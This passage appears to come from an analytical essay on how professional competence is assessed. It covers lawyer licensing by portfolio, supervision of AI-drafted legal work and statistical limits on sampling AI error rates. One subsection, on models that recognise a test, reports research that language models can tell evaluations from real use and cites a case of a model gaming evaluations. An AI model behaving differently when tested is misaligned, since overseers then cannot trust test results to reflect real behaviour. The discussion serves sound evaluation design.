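For client meetings and negotiations, leniency is harder to detect. The bar recommends that nobody supervise more than two candidates at once, which is good for the candidates but leaves few ratings from each supervisor to check. Supervisors may also have a reason to be generous if their firm needs another lawyer soon. Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, interviewed Bayley Rea, who became a lawyer through the programme, and her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank. Their firm, in a small town that struggles to attract lawyers,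 agreed to take Rea on partly because she was likely to stay. There is no sign that this affected Rea's ratings, and a firm that plans to keep someone also has good reason to find out whether she is competent.

The examiners may know little about the candidate's field, so they cannot always catch legal errors that the supervisor missed, and they rely partly on the supervisor's assurance that the analysis is correct. They also look up the authorities cited, and may check more of them if the candidate did all her research on Google.

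Finding a placement can be difficult. The bar keeps no directory of willing supervisors and suggests that candidates ask law school careers offices, local bar groups and lawyers they already know. This probably favours people with connections. Rea rang one of the few firms in her town and made her own case. The rules on pay protect candidates from working for almost nothing, but also make them more expensive to hire. The rules allow exceptions for candidates who have a grant, or who do unpaid work for clients the employer does not charge.

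Supervision also takes time. Tucker told Pampena that it was like taking on one and a half times her usual caseload, because she had to review everything Rea wrote and help her find suitable work. Rea had trouble finding negotiations and sometimes had to contrive them with much more experienced lawyers. The bar has since widened the negotiation requirement to include mediations, settlement conferences and some arbitrations. As a last resort, it will pair two candidates to negotiate with each other by email, or supply an invented problem for a written piece.

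A candidate who loses her supervisor keeps credit for the work she has done, but her licence is suspended until the bar approves a new supervisor. The risk of suspension could make her reluctant to complain about poor supervision. The programme has ombudspersons, but they can't give her another job.

### Protecting clients' secrets

An examiner in medicine can ask a patient for permission to watch, but a lawyer's papers may also contain information that would help the client's opponent. Oregon requires the client's consent before a candidate submits any document about that client's case, even a public one. The candidate replaces names and places with general descriptions, such as "the landlord", so that the examiner can still follow the argument. The supervisor checks these changes and lists the other parties, their lawyers and the court, so that the bar can keep the document away from examiners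 with a conflict of interest.

The Oregon State Bar sends back work with redaction errors before grading, but occasionally an error reaches an examiner. For client meetings, the Bar avoids most of this risk by collecting only the ratings and cover sheets. This protects clients well, but it also prevents anyone outside the firm from checking how the candidate treated them.

### First results and other states

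Four of the first five people licensed through the programme were 2024 graduates of one school, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program*. The dean of Willamette, another Oregon law school, told the ABA Journal that roughly 10% of its 2024 graduates were taking this route.

The 675 hours would take about 17 weeks of full-time work, but nobody in the first year got a licence in under seven months, and the average was 11. Every candidate exceeded the required hours while trying to complete the other parts, so the portfolio is evidently harder to complete than the hours. Rea had failed the bar exam after studying in the intensive care unit where her father was a patient. Tucker thinks the portfolio may be harder than the bar exam. Neither is a disinterested witness. It will take years of data on complaints and malpractice claims to show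 whether lawyers licensed this way serve clients better or worse.

A licence earned through the portfolio does not transfer as easily as a bar exam score. Fourteen states admit experienced lawyers from elsewhere only if they have passed a "written bar examination". Oregon's Supreme Court has ruled that the portfolio counts as an examination under Oregon law, but other states have not yet had to decide whether it meets their own rules. Washington's Supreme Court is considering a portfolio route, and Pampena reports that nearly a dozen states are piloting, studying or developing alternatives to the bar exam.

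The State Bar of California proposed a pilot in which provisionally licensed lawyers would submit portfolios instead of taking the bar exam. The California Supreme Court rejected the proposal in October 2024, citing ethical and practical problems. Four months later, the conventional exam went badly wrong. The state bar's *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report* acknowledges "widespread challenges" for candidates, which led to refunds and adjusted scores. The bar has since prepared a new recommendation on the exam's future. The failed exam shows that written exams have practical problems too, though it does not resolve the court's objections to portfolios.

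### England's work experience and skills exam

England and Wales also require supervised work but do not use it to decide whether someone is competent. Since 2021, most new solicitors have needed two years of qualifying work experience, or the part-time equivalent, with up to four organisations. Time in a law firm counts, and time as a paralegal or as a volunteer in a student law clinic can too.

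A solicitor or a firm's compliance officer then signs a form confirming how long the candidate worked, that the work gave her a chance to develop some of the skills a solicitor needs, and whether any concerns arose about her character. The signer does not certify that she acquired those skills, and could truthfully sign the same form for a candidate who spent two years drafting muddled letters as for one who drafted excellent letters.

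The assessment happens in the Solicitors Qualifying Examination. Its first stage tests legal knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The second has 16 simulated tasks, 12 written and four oral, covering interviewing, advocacy, research, writing, drafting and case analysis. In the interviews, the assessor plays the client and marks the candidate on skills but not on law. The candidate then writes a note of the meeting, and a solicitor marks its legal content.

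The English exam gives every candidate the same tasks and an independent marker, and it spares employers from judging people they may want to keep. But the result depends on the total score, so good drafting can make up for a poor interview, whereas in Oregon a candidate must pass both client meetings. The exam also reaches only the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid, and the people who saw the candidate work with real clients for two years have no say in whether she passes.

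## Assessing legal AI under supervision

An AI system cannot hold a law licence. When it drafts a letter or a court claim, a lawyer is responsible for the result, much as she would be for a paralegal's work. Professional rules therefore focus on what the lawyer must check, and mostly leave her to find out how good the system is.

### The supervising lawyer's duties

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most American states have adopted in some form, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Lawyers who use such tools must understand roughly what they can and cannot do, protect clients' secrets and verify the output. The ABA relied partly on Model Rule 5.3, its rule about non-lawyer assistance, which requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that her paralegals and outside suppliers act in ways compatible with her own duties.

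How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The ABA's example is a tool that summarises long contracts. If the lawyer has compared its summaries with a subset of the contracts and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. This is a small test of the tool itself, but the lawyer designs it, and the ABA did not specify how many contracts she should read or how accurate the summaries should be.

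Courts have mostly dealt with lawyers who did not check AI output. In *Ayinde* (2025), England's High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist, probably because she had used AI. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court said judges would probably refer lawyers who file false citations to their regulator. A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case. One had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the others had let the motions be filed under their names.

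The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, warned that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI properly are likely to be referred to the SRA, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In August the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), reminding solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it.

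In these cases it did not matter how often the tool invented citations. A lawyer does her duty regarding citations if she checks every one and is at fault if she checks none, whether the tool is usually right or wrong half the time. This is a sensible rule for disciplining lawyers, but it does not help a firm decide whether to use the tool.

Invented cases are among the easier errors to catch, because a lawyer can look them up. The Law Gazette reports concern about real, plausible clauses that are wrong for the matter, and about relevant cases that an AI system has left out. A lawyer has to know both the client's problem and the law to notice either error.

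English law already allows lighter supervision of people when the work is routine. In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor may delegate litigation tasks to staff who are not licensed to conduct litigation, if she supervises them properly and keeps responsibility. Some tasks need her approval beforehand, but for routine ones, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough.

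The SRA then rewrote its supervision guidance. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an arrangement the SRA would not accept: a solicitor with her own cases supervised ten paralegals but reviewed their work only every few months. Solicitor News' *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling* reports that firms should also record their supervision arrangements and the reasons for them. *Mazur* concerned work done by people, so it does not settle how far a solicitor may rely on sampling when software does the work.

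### Garfield.Law

In May 2025, the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm's system handles a claim. Suppose a plumber uploads an unpaid invoice. The system checks whether he still has time to sue and, if the customer is a company, whether it looks solvent. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer disputes the debt, the system asks the plumber why and drafts a reply. It can then issue a claim, answer a defence and prepare the papers for trial, but a person has to argue the case in court.

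Under the SRA's authorisation, the system cannot propose case law, which removes the main risk in *Ayinde*, and it needs the client's approval for each step. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* (2025), the founders said that a conventional rule-based program controls what the language models may do. For example, it checks the £10,000 limit and the deadline for suing.

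Client approval is a better check on facts than on law. In Long's example, the system finds a company number on an invoice and mistakes it for the user's own. The user can correct that at once, but a plumber who has never sued anyone is unlikely to notice that his claim leaves out an argument he needed.

A lawyer therefore checks the documents too. At the launch, Young told Legal IT Insider that he was checking everything before it went out and would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach" (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*). The Law Gazette pointed out that he could not keep checking everything himself if the system became widely used.

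Almost a year later, a lawyer was still checking every document that a language model had helped to create, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). Young said that lawyers rarely had to adjust anything and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right, since a tired reviewer can introduce errors. But a low rate of corrections could also mean that reviewers miss errors, as the doctors did with drafted messages to patients. Garfield could find out by having a second lawyer compare a sample of drafts before and after review and count the errors that the first lawyer fixed, missed and introduced. In July 2026, *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) still described Young as the firm's oversight layer, reviewing content and handling escalations.

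The SRA spent eight months on the application. It looked at the product, the risks and the founders, and sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Young recalls the regulator telling him that a product at the level of a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. But the SRA's announcement describes checks on the firm's processes and gives no score on a set of cases that would show whether Garfield reaches that level. The SRA planned to monitor the firm closely, and the founders described quarterly meetings with the regulator.

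Garfield's named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A client who loses money through an error can therefore pursue a regulated firm, which would not be possible with a general chatbot. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, to advise on immigration. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas in discussing LawFairy that he doubts whether complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. LawFairy's rule-based system could also miss an exception that applies to a client's situation.

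On 14 May 2026, a Garfield client won at trial for the first time. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the client, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. Garfield had drafted her claim, her answer to the counterclaim and four witness statements, and had prepared the trial bundle, but a barrister argued the case.

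Young took the judge's silence about Garfield's papers as a compliment. The papers were evidently good enough for the case to go ahead, but the judge's job was to decide who was right about an oral agreement, and that didn't require grading the drafting. One win is also weak evidence about the other claims. Garfield reports that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, or roughly £830 for each claim started. Outsiders cannot tell how well the system did without knowing how many users gave up, lost, or would have been paid after sending their own reminder. Garfield receives about a dozen new claims a week, so it has not yet had to show that its checks would work on a large scale.

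### Grading AI's legal work against lawyers' work

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, has come closer to assessing the systems themselves. For its first legal report, in February 2025, it gave AI products and lawyers the same tasks, using material from law firms. On questions about a document, the best product, Harvey, scored 94.8% and the lawyers 70.1%. On redlining (marking up changes to a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7% and Harvey 65.0%. In a second report that October, on legal research, three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

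The products have changed since then, so the exact scores matter less than the difference between tasks. A firm that chose Harvey for its answers about documents would have been wrong to assume it could also redline a contract. The results also depend on which lawyers took part, as AMIE's depended on its comparison doctors. A specialist who redlines contracts every day might have scored well above 79.7%.

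OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares finished work more directly. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including law, set tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. This method resembles the blind grading in Oregon's portfolio exam, but OpenAI released only five tasks per occupation. Five documents are too few to license a graduate, and they cover hardly any of the work lawyers do.

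*APEX-Agents*, published in January 2026 by the AI training company Mercor, set longer tasks in corporate law, banking and consulting, in which the system had to find what it needed among a project's files. The best system completed 24% of the 480 tasks on the first attempt. Newer systems would probably do better. A language model marked the results against checklists written by professionals. This made a large test affordable, but the marking could miss problems that weren't on the checklists.

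Evaluators in these studies can grade a memo or a marked-up contract, but they choose the task and supply the files. In practice, a lawyer may first have to discover that the client hasn't handed over the most important letter.

### A portfolio for an AI that drafts tenancy claims

Young has mentioned housing disrepair claims as a possible next area for Garfield. Suppose another firm in England already uses an AI system to interview tenants and draft such claims, with a solicitor checking each one. An English landlord is usually liable for a fault inside the home only after learning about it and failing to repair it within a reasonable time. The outcome can therefore depend on when the tenant reported the fault.

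The firm wants to move from checking every draft to checking a sample. It could support its case with a portfolio like the following example, which uses invented numbers.

| Contents | Who selects them | What the grader verifies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary matters, each with the tenant's messages and evidence, the AI's first draft and the version sent | An outside evaluator, at random from everyone who began a claim in the past six months | The facts match the evidence, the law is correct, the deadline is right and nothing important is missing |
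| 20 matters that a solicitor heavily rewrote, that the system escalated or that led to a complaint | The same evaluator, at random from each group | What went wrong, and whether the firm caught it in time |
| 30 interviews with standardised clients | The evaluator writes the cases | The system asks for missing facts, refuses to write anything false and passes emergencies to a solicitor |
| The outcome of every matter, a year after it closed | The firm supplies the full list | Repairs done, money paid, deadlines missed |
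| A log of system versions and supervision arrangements | The firm supplies all of it | Which version did the work, and who checked it |

The grader needs the AI's first draft because the letter sent to the landlord shows only how well the AI and the solicitor work together. If the solicitor corrected a wrong date in a third of the drafts, the final letters might all be excellent, but the firm should still check the AI's drafts.

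Two housing solicitors could grade each matter separately, after the evaluator has removed the tenant's and landlord's names and addresses. The evaluator should keep the dates, because the graders need them to check the notice and the deadline. A medical detail, such as a child's asthma, might identify the family but may also affect the compensation, so the evaluator could keep the condition and remove the hospital's name. For some matters, other solicitors could draft a claim from the same papers, and the graders would mark both drafts, presented in the same format, without knowing who wrote them.

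One standardised client could say she reported a leak in March, although her text messages show she first mentioned it in June. She could then ask the system to write March because the earlier date would get her more money. The system should refuse, explain why and tell the solicitor. A few dozen ordinary matters might never include such a request.

### Selection, secrecy and late harm

A vendor that chose its own samples could make a very poor system look good. If only 5% of the system's drafts were sound, a batch of 1,000 would still contain about 50 sound ones, enough to fill the writing part of Oregon's portfolio six times. A random sample of eight drafts would almost certainly reveal how poor the system was.

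The evaluator also has to draw the sample from everyone who began a claim, as in the invented portfolio. If the system wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim, it never drafts one, so a sample of finished claims would leave her out. The evaluator should choose the matters after the work is finished, or the solicitors might take more care over the ones they know someone will read.

Legal professional privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer secret, makes outside review difficult. The firm could ask tenants for permission, but tenants who are happy with the service may be more likely to agree. The evaluator should at least record how many refused and compare their case outcomes with those of the tenants who agreed.

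A regulator may be better placed to read the files. The New Law Journal (2025) reports that the SRA reviewed 50 files at firms handling large numbers of consumer claims. Eleven lacked identity checks and 39 lacked checks against sanctions lists. An inspector can spot a missing identity check without knowing much housing law, but the SRA would need housing solicitors to judge whether a claim was well drafted.

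Using a language model as the grader would not avoid the problem. In its 2026 warning notice, the SRA quotes the Upper Tribunal's view that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and warns that the client may lose privilege permanently. The firm would need a secure system that does not retain the files or train on them without permission. Standardised clients are easier for an outside evaluator to use because their confidential information is fictional.

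Some errors take longer to surface than any portfolio covers. Today's Conveyancer describes a property law firm that was fined £15,000 for failing to supervise a team of paralegals regularly. The team's standard advice was wrong for five years because the paralegals had not noticed that a developer client had changed its leases. An AI system could make the same kind of mistake by drafting hundreds of settlements with a clause that waives the tenant's right to claim for an illness. A tenant might discover this only when her child falls ill three years later.

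By then the firm may have replaced the system several times, so it will need the version log to find out which version was at fault. Once a solicitor finds the bad clause, the firm can search every past settlement for it and contact the other tenants before they are harmed. This would be much harder if paralegals had worded each letter individually.

Bar authorities also check a new lawyer's character, including any convictions or dishonesty. An AI system has no comparable past. The standardised client with the false date tests whether the system will write a lie in one situation, but a system that refuses may still lie in other situations or after an update.

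Garfield's founders do have track records, and the SRA looked closely at them before authorising the firm. A regulator deciding whether to reduce supervision could also look at how the firm has behaved since. Its error log would show whether it reported its mistakes, how long it took to tell the affected tenants, and whether it stayed within its permitted scope when it could have earned more by exceeding that scope.

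## From a few observed cases to a whole population

The solicitors in the invented tenancy portfolio would have to use the 50 matters they grade to judge thousands of claims they never read. Supervisors of trainees face the same problem on a smaller scale, and medical educators have spent decades working out how many cases a supervisor needs to see. Their answer is of limited use for evaluating AI, because they mainly wanted to compare candidates with one another.

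### Case specificity

A good performance on one case is weak evidence about the next, so *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one kind of clinical exam, advises examiners to sample situations broadly. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a Dutch study, reports that the correlation between performances on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3, and that disagreement between raters causes less error than variation between cases.

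Let r be the reliability of a single encounter, which is roughly the correlation between a group's scores on two different encounters. Then

reliability of n encounters = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the formula from the first section in another form, with r equal to V / (V + E). If r is 0.3, ten encounters give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81.

| Encounters | Reliability if r = 0.1 | Reliability if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
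| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula fits at least one real exam well. Candidates in intensive care medicine in Australia and New Zealand examine two real patients in front of two examiners, and *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia* reports a reliability of 0.42 for this exam. That implies an r of about 0.27, so the formula requires 11 patients for a reliability of 0.8, which matches the paper's figure. Differences between examiners made up only 3.5% of the variation in scores, so adding examiners would hardly help. However, the examiners could discuss each candidate before settling their marks, which may have hidden some disagreement.

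Published reliability figures for the mini-CEX vary widely. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, a review, cites one study in which ten encounters gave a reliability of 0.4 and 50 gave 0.8, which implies that the reliability of a single encounter, r, was about 0.07. In another study, eight encounters with one examiner were enough for 0.8, which implies an r of about 0.33. The trainees in the second study may have differed more from one another. A supervisor who likes a trainee may also give her eight similar scores, which would make the scores repeatable without making them accurate.

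Counting forms can also overstate the amount of evidence. In *Examining the educational impact of the mini-CEX*, a randomised trial, participants had 8.4 assessments each on average, but assessors rated counselling in only 31% of them. Each person therefore had between two and three ratings of counselling on average, which gives a reliability of about 0.5 even if r is 0.3.

The formula treats all variation between encounters as a single source of error. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, a study of heart ultrasound, points out that the examiner, the case and the occasion all affect a score at once, while traditional measures of reliability allow for only one of these. Generalisability theory separates them. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* explains that the theory calls each source of variation a facet.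 Researchers first estimate how much of the variation comes from each facet and from combinations of facets, such as an examiner who is harsh about one particular case. They then use these estimates to predict the effect of changes such as using more stations and fewer examiners.

An evaluator could plan a test of an AI system in the same way, treating the case, its wording, the run and the reviewer as facets. She might write 100 cases in five wordings each and run every version ten times. If the answers differ a lot between wordings, as they did for two users in Bean's study, she needs more wordings as well as more cases.

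### The error rate of one system

Reliability measures how well an exam tells candidates apart. Imagine ten prescribing systems that make serious errors in 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of cases. A long enough exam would rank them almost perfectly, with a reliability close to 1, but even the best would make 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 cases. A regulator deciding whether one system may prescribe needs to know how often that system makes serious errors, which reliability does not measure.

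The first section gave a margin of error for a single system's average, the square root of E/n. This breaks down when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated margin is zero, as though the evaluator had proved the system perfect. She should instead ask what error rate could still plausibly have produced a clean record. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is the upper 95% bound:

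p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper 95% bound | Serious errors this would mean in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. If reviewers checked one renewal for each patient and found no serious errors, the record would still be compatible with as many as 240 serious errors in the next 100,000 renewals. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 1,250 cases are too few to show that. A single serious error would raise the upper bound from 240 to about 380.

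The table also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they caught only 30%, about the rate in the experiment with drafted patient messages, finding no serious errors in 1,250 cases would be compatible with a serious error rate of 0.8%, or 800 in 100,000.

Whether 240 errors is too many depends partly on how many serious errors doctors make in the same task, and nobody has a good figure for that. A study comparing a system with doctors would need about 20,000 cases in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference if the system's error rate were 0.12% and the doctors' rate were 0.24%.

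Small samples also make pass marks unreliable. Under Legion's limit of four disagreements in its first 250 requests, a system with a true agreement rate of 97% has about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of failing. The next stage, with its stricter mark and 1,000 requests, would almost certainly stop the 97% system, but by then the pharmacy would already have received those prescriptions.

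Once doctors review only a sample of cases, they may miss every serious error. If a service makes ten serious errors in a month and doctors read a random 10% of its cases, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample includes none of them. With a 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement also allows, the chance is about 60%.

These odds improve with time. If the system kept making ten serious errors a month, a 10% sample would almost certainly include at least one within six months. But if the reviewers recognised only 30% of the errors they read, there would still be about a 16% chance that they had found none of the 60 serious errors made by then.

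### When the patients differ from the sample

All this arithmetic assumes that the reviewed cases are independent of one another and represent the cases the system will later handle, and either assumption could be wrong.

In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE in Boston, the patients spoke mainly English, had a single complaint and had an account on the clinic's online portal. By the table, 100 chats without a safety stop give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of safety stops for similar patients under similar conditions. That bound doesn't apply to someone who speaks mainly Portuguese and has three problems and no account. Similarly, if nearly all of the first 1,250 patients in a Utah pilot used the service in English, the state would learn little about how well it works in Spanish.

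Even a random sample can provide very little information about a small group. If a condition affects one in 200 patients, there is about a 29% chance that 250 random cases include no one with it. A sample of 1,250 would include about six, and finding no errors in those six cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group.

For the same reason, the requirement in Nolla's agreement that the system never miss a hard stop is demanding only if many patients should trigger one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 500 patients. If 20 of those patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible, only those 20 would test the requirement, and even if the system stopped all of them, it might still miss up to 14% of such patients in future.

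Errors also tend to cluster. If a system misreads one laboratory's format for kidney results, it will misread them for every patient who uses that laboratory. Suppose the 1,250 cases come from 25 clinics with 50 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes at the same clinic is 0.05. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45, which leaves the equivalent of about 360 independent cases. The upper bound then rises from 0.24% to roughly 0.8%. This correction is only rough when errors are so rare.

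Finally, people change how they use a system. A patient who finds that mentioning dizziness means waiting for a doctor may leave it out next time. A doctor who has seen a year of good drafts may stop reading them properly. A bound from the pilot's first months would not cover either change, even if the software stayed the same.

### One model's mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 doctors care for 100,000 patients, 300 of whom take a blood pressure drug that would be dangerous with a common antibiotic. If one doctor in ten does not know this, about 30 of the 300 are at risk. If a single AI system with a 10% chance of the same gap in its knowledge replaces the doctors, the expected number at risk is still 30, but the actual number will be close to either 0 or 300.

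The doctors who know about the danger also protect some of their colleagues' patients, because a patient may see a different doctor next time. If every clinic uses the same AI system, a second opinion is likely to repeat the mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, describes the errors of one model used by many institutions as perfectly correlated. The correlation is slightly weaker for language models, which can give different answers to the same case, but 1,000 copies still make far more similar errors than 1,000 people do.

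Like copies of an AI model, doctors can share the same errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. In the 1980s, many doctors gave flecainide and similar drugs to patients who had an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack, until a 1989 trial found that the drugs were killing people. A developer that discovers a comparable error in a model can correct every copy within days, whereas thousands of doctors had to read about the trial and change their habits. But the model's error may be harder to discover if every clinic uses that model, because there is no different practice to compare it with.

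Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own method, the group may make worse decisions overall if everyone switches to it. In hiring, for example, an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm may be accepted by another, but this is less likely if both use the same algorithm. The result does not carry over directly to medicine, because clinics do not compete to pick the best patients, but patients do benefit from independent second opinions.

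*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examined whether the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably made this more common, and the effect on individuals was generally larger than the effect on groups. A regulator that compared only average error rates for men and women, or for English and Spanish speakers, might therefore overlook individuals whom every system fails. The results for sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for many tasks, were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. So a regulator can't tell how many errors two hospital tools share just from knowing that they use the same foundation model.

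Buying systems from different companies does less to avoid shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

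The same researchers simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such measurement depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The comparison with random choice assumes that all the wrong answers are equally plausible. If one of them is a classic trap, medical students would probably choose it too. A better test for a regulator would be whether two AI systems share more errors on a set of cases than two doctors do.

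The answer matters to a hospital that wants one model to check another. If each is wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If the second model is wrong in half the cases that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in 50 cases in 10,000. The hospital would still notice some of those errors because the two models gave different wrong answers, but by Kim's figures it would miss many.

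A hospital may be able to choose models that fail on different patients. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the theoretical limits on overcoming correlated errors, cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same person. In the meantime, a hospital can run both candidate checkers on past cases in which the first model made a serious mistake, and choose the one that catches more of them.

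### Models that recognise a test

A sample of test cases can also mislead if the system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The area under the curve, the measure that Epic used for its sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

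Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognised a test when asked directly, not whether they acted on that recognition. But they cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed evaluations, and experiments in which changing the internal signals linked to test recognition changed safety-related behaviour. Their transcripts came from chats and coding sessions, so it is unclear how well models would recognise a standardised patient or a planted prescription request. A model might easily spot an invented patient who mentions every symptom in the right order.

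An evaluator can check whether a model recognises tests by giving it a mixture of her test cases and real messages and asking which are which. She can also compare its results on invented cases with its results on real past ones. If it escalates 95% of the invented emergencies but 80% of the real ones, she should not rely on the 95% figure, because the model may be recognising the test or the real emergencies may be harder to spot.

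### Thousands of observations, few reviewers

Unlike a medical school, someone evaluating an AI can rerun a case under identical conditions and collect more observations in an afternoon than a supervisor makes in a career. But reruns add little information about how the AI would handle other cases. Running 250 cases 100 times each produces 25,000 outputs, but it still tests only 250 cases and leaves the AI untested on patients unlike those.

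She can also choose which cases to review. To find 300 patients with a condition that affects one in 200, she would need a random sample of about 60,000 cases. If the service has the right records, software can pick out 300 such patients directly. Suppose she reviews those 300 and 700 randomly chosen patients without the condition, and finds 12 serious errors in the first group and none in the second. The combined error rate of 1.2% doesn't estimate the rate across all patients, because she deliberately included so many rare cases. The rate among patients with the condition is 4%, which would add about 20 errors per 100,000 patients overall. For everyone else, finding no errors in 700 cases gives an upper bound of about 0.43% on the error rate.

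In this example, the service should immediately stop handling patients in the rare group, even though the overall error rate is still fairly uncertain. A random sample of 1,000 would have included about five of these patients and probably none of the errors.

Someone qualified still has to decide whether each output is wrong. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 30,000 cases in the last row of the table would take 5,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for two to three clinicians. Having two people judge each case separately would double that, and a new version of the model could require repeating much of the work.

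Automatic screening can make better use of the reviewers' time. If 100,000 cases contain 100 serious errors, and a screening program flags 2,000 cases that contain 80 of those errors, doctors who read the flagged cases could find up to 80 errors. If they read 2,000 random cases instead, they would expect to find two.

But the flagged cases cannot show how many errors the program missed. If doctors also read 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged cases and found nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 147 serious errors among the rest. The actual number in this example is 20, but the doctors could not know that.

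A screening program built on a language model may also miss the errors that matter most. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Such a program is safer when combined with simple rules, such as a maximum dose for each drug, and with complaints from pharmacists and patients.

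The most careful reviewers should read the randomly sampled cases, because missing an error there makes the whole service look safer than it is. Doctronic already has to send the state redacted excerpts from a random sample of its cases every month. If the state drew the sample itself and paid independent doctors to read a few hundred complete cases a month, it would get a better estimate of the error rate than the company's agreement figures provide.
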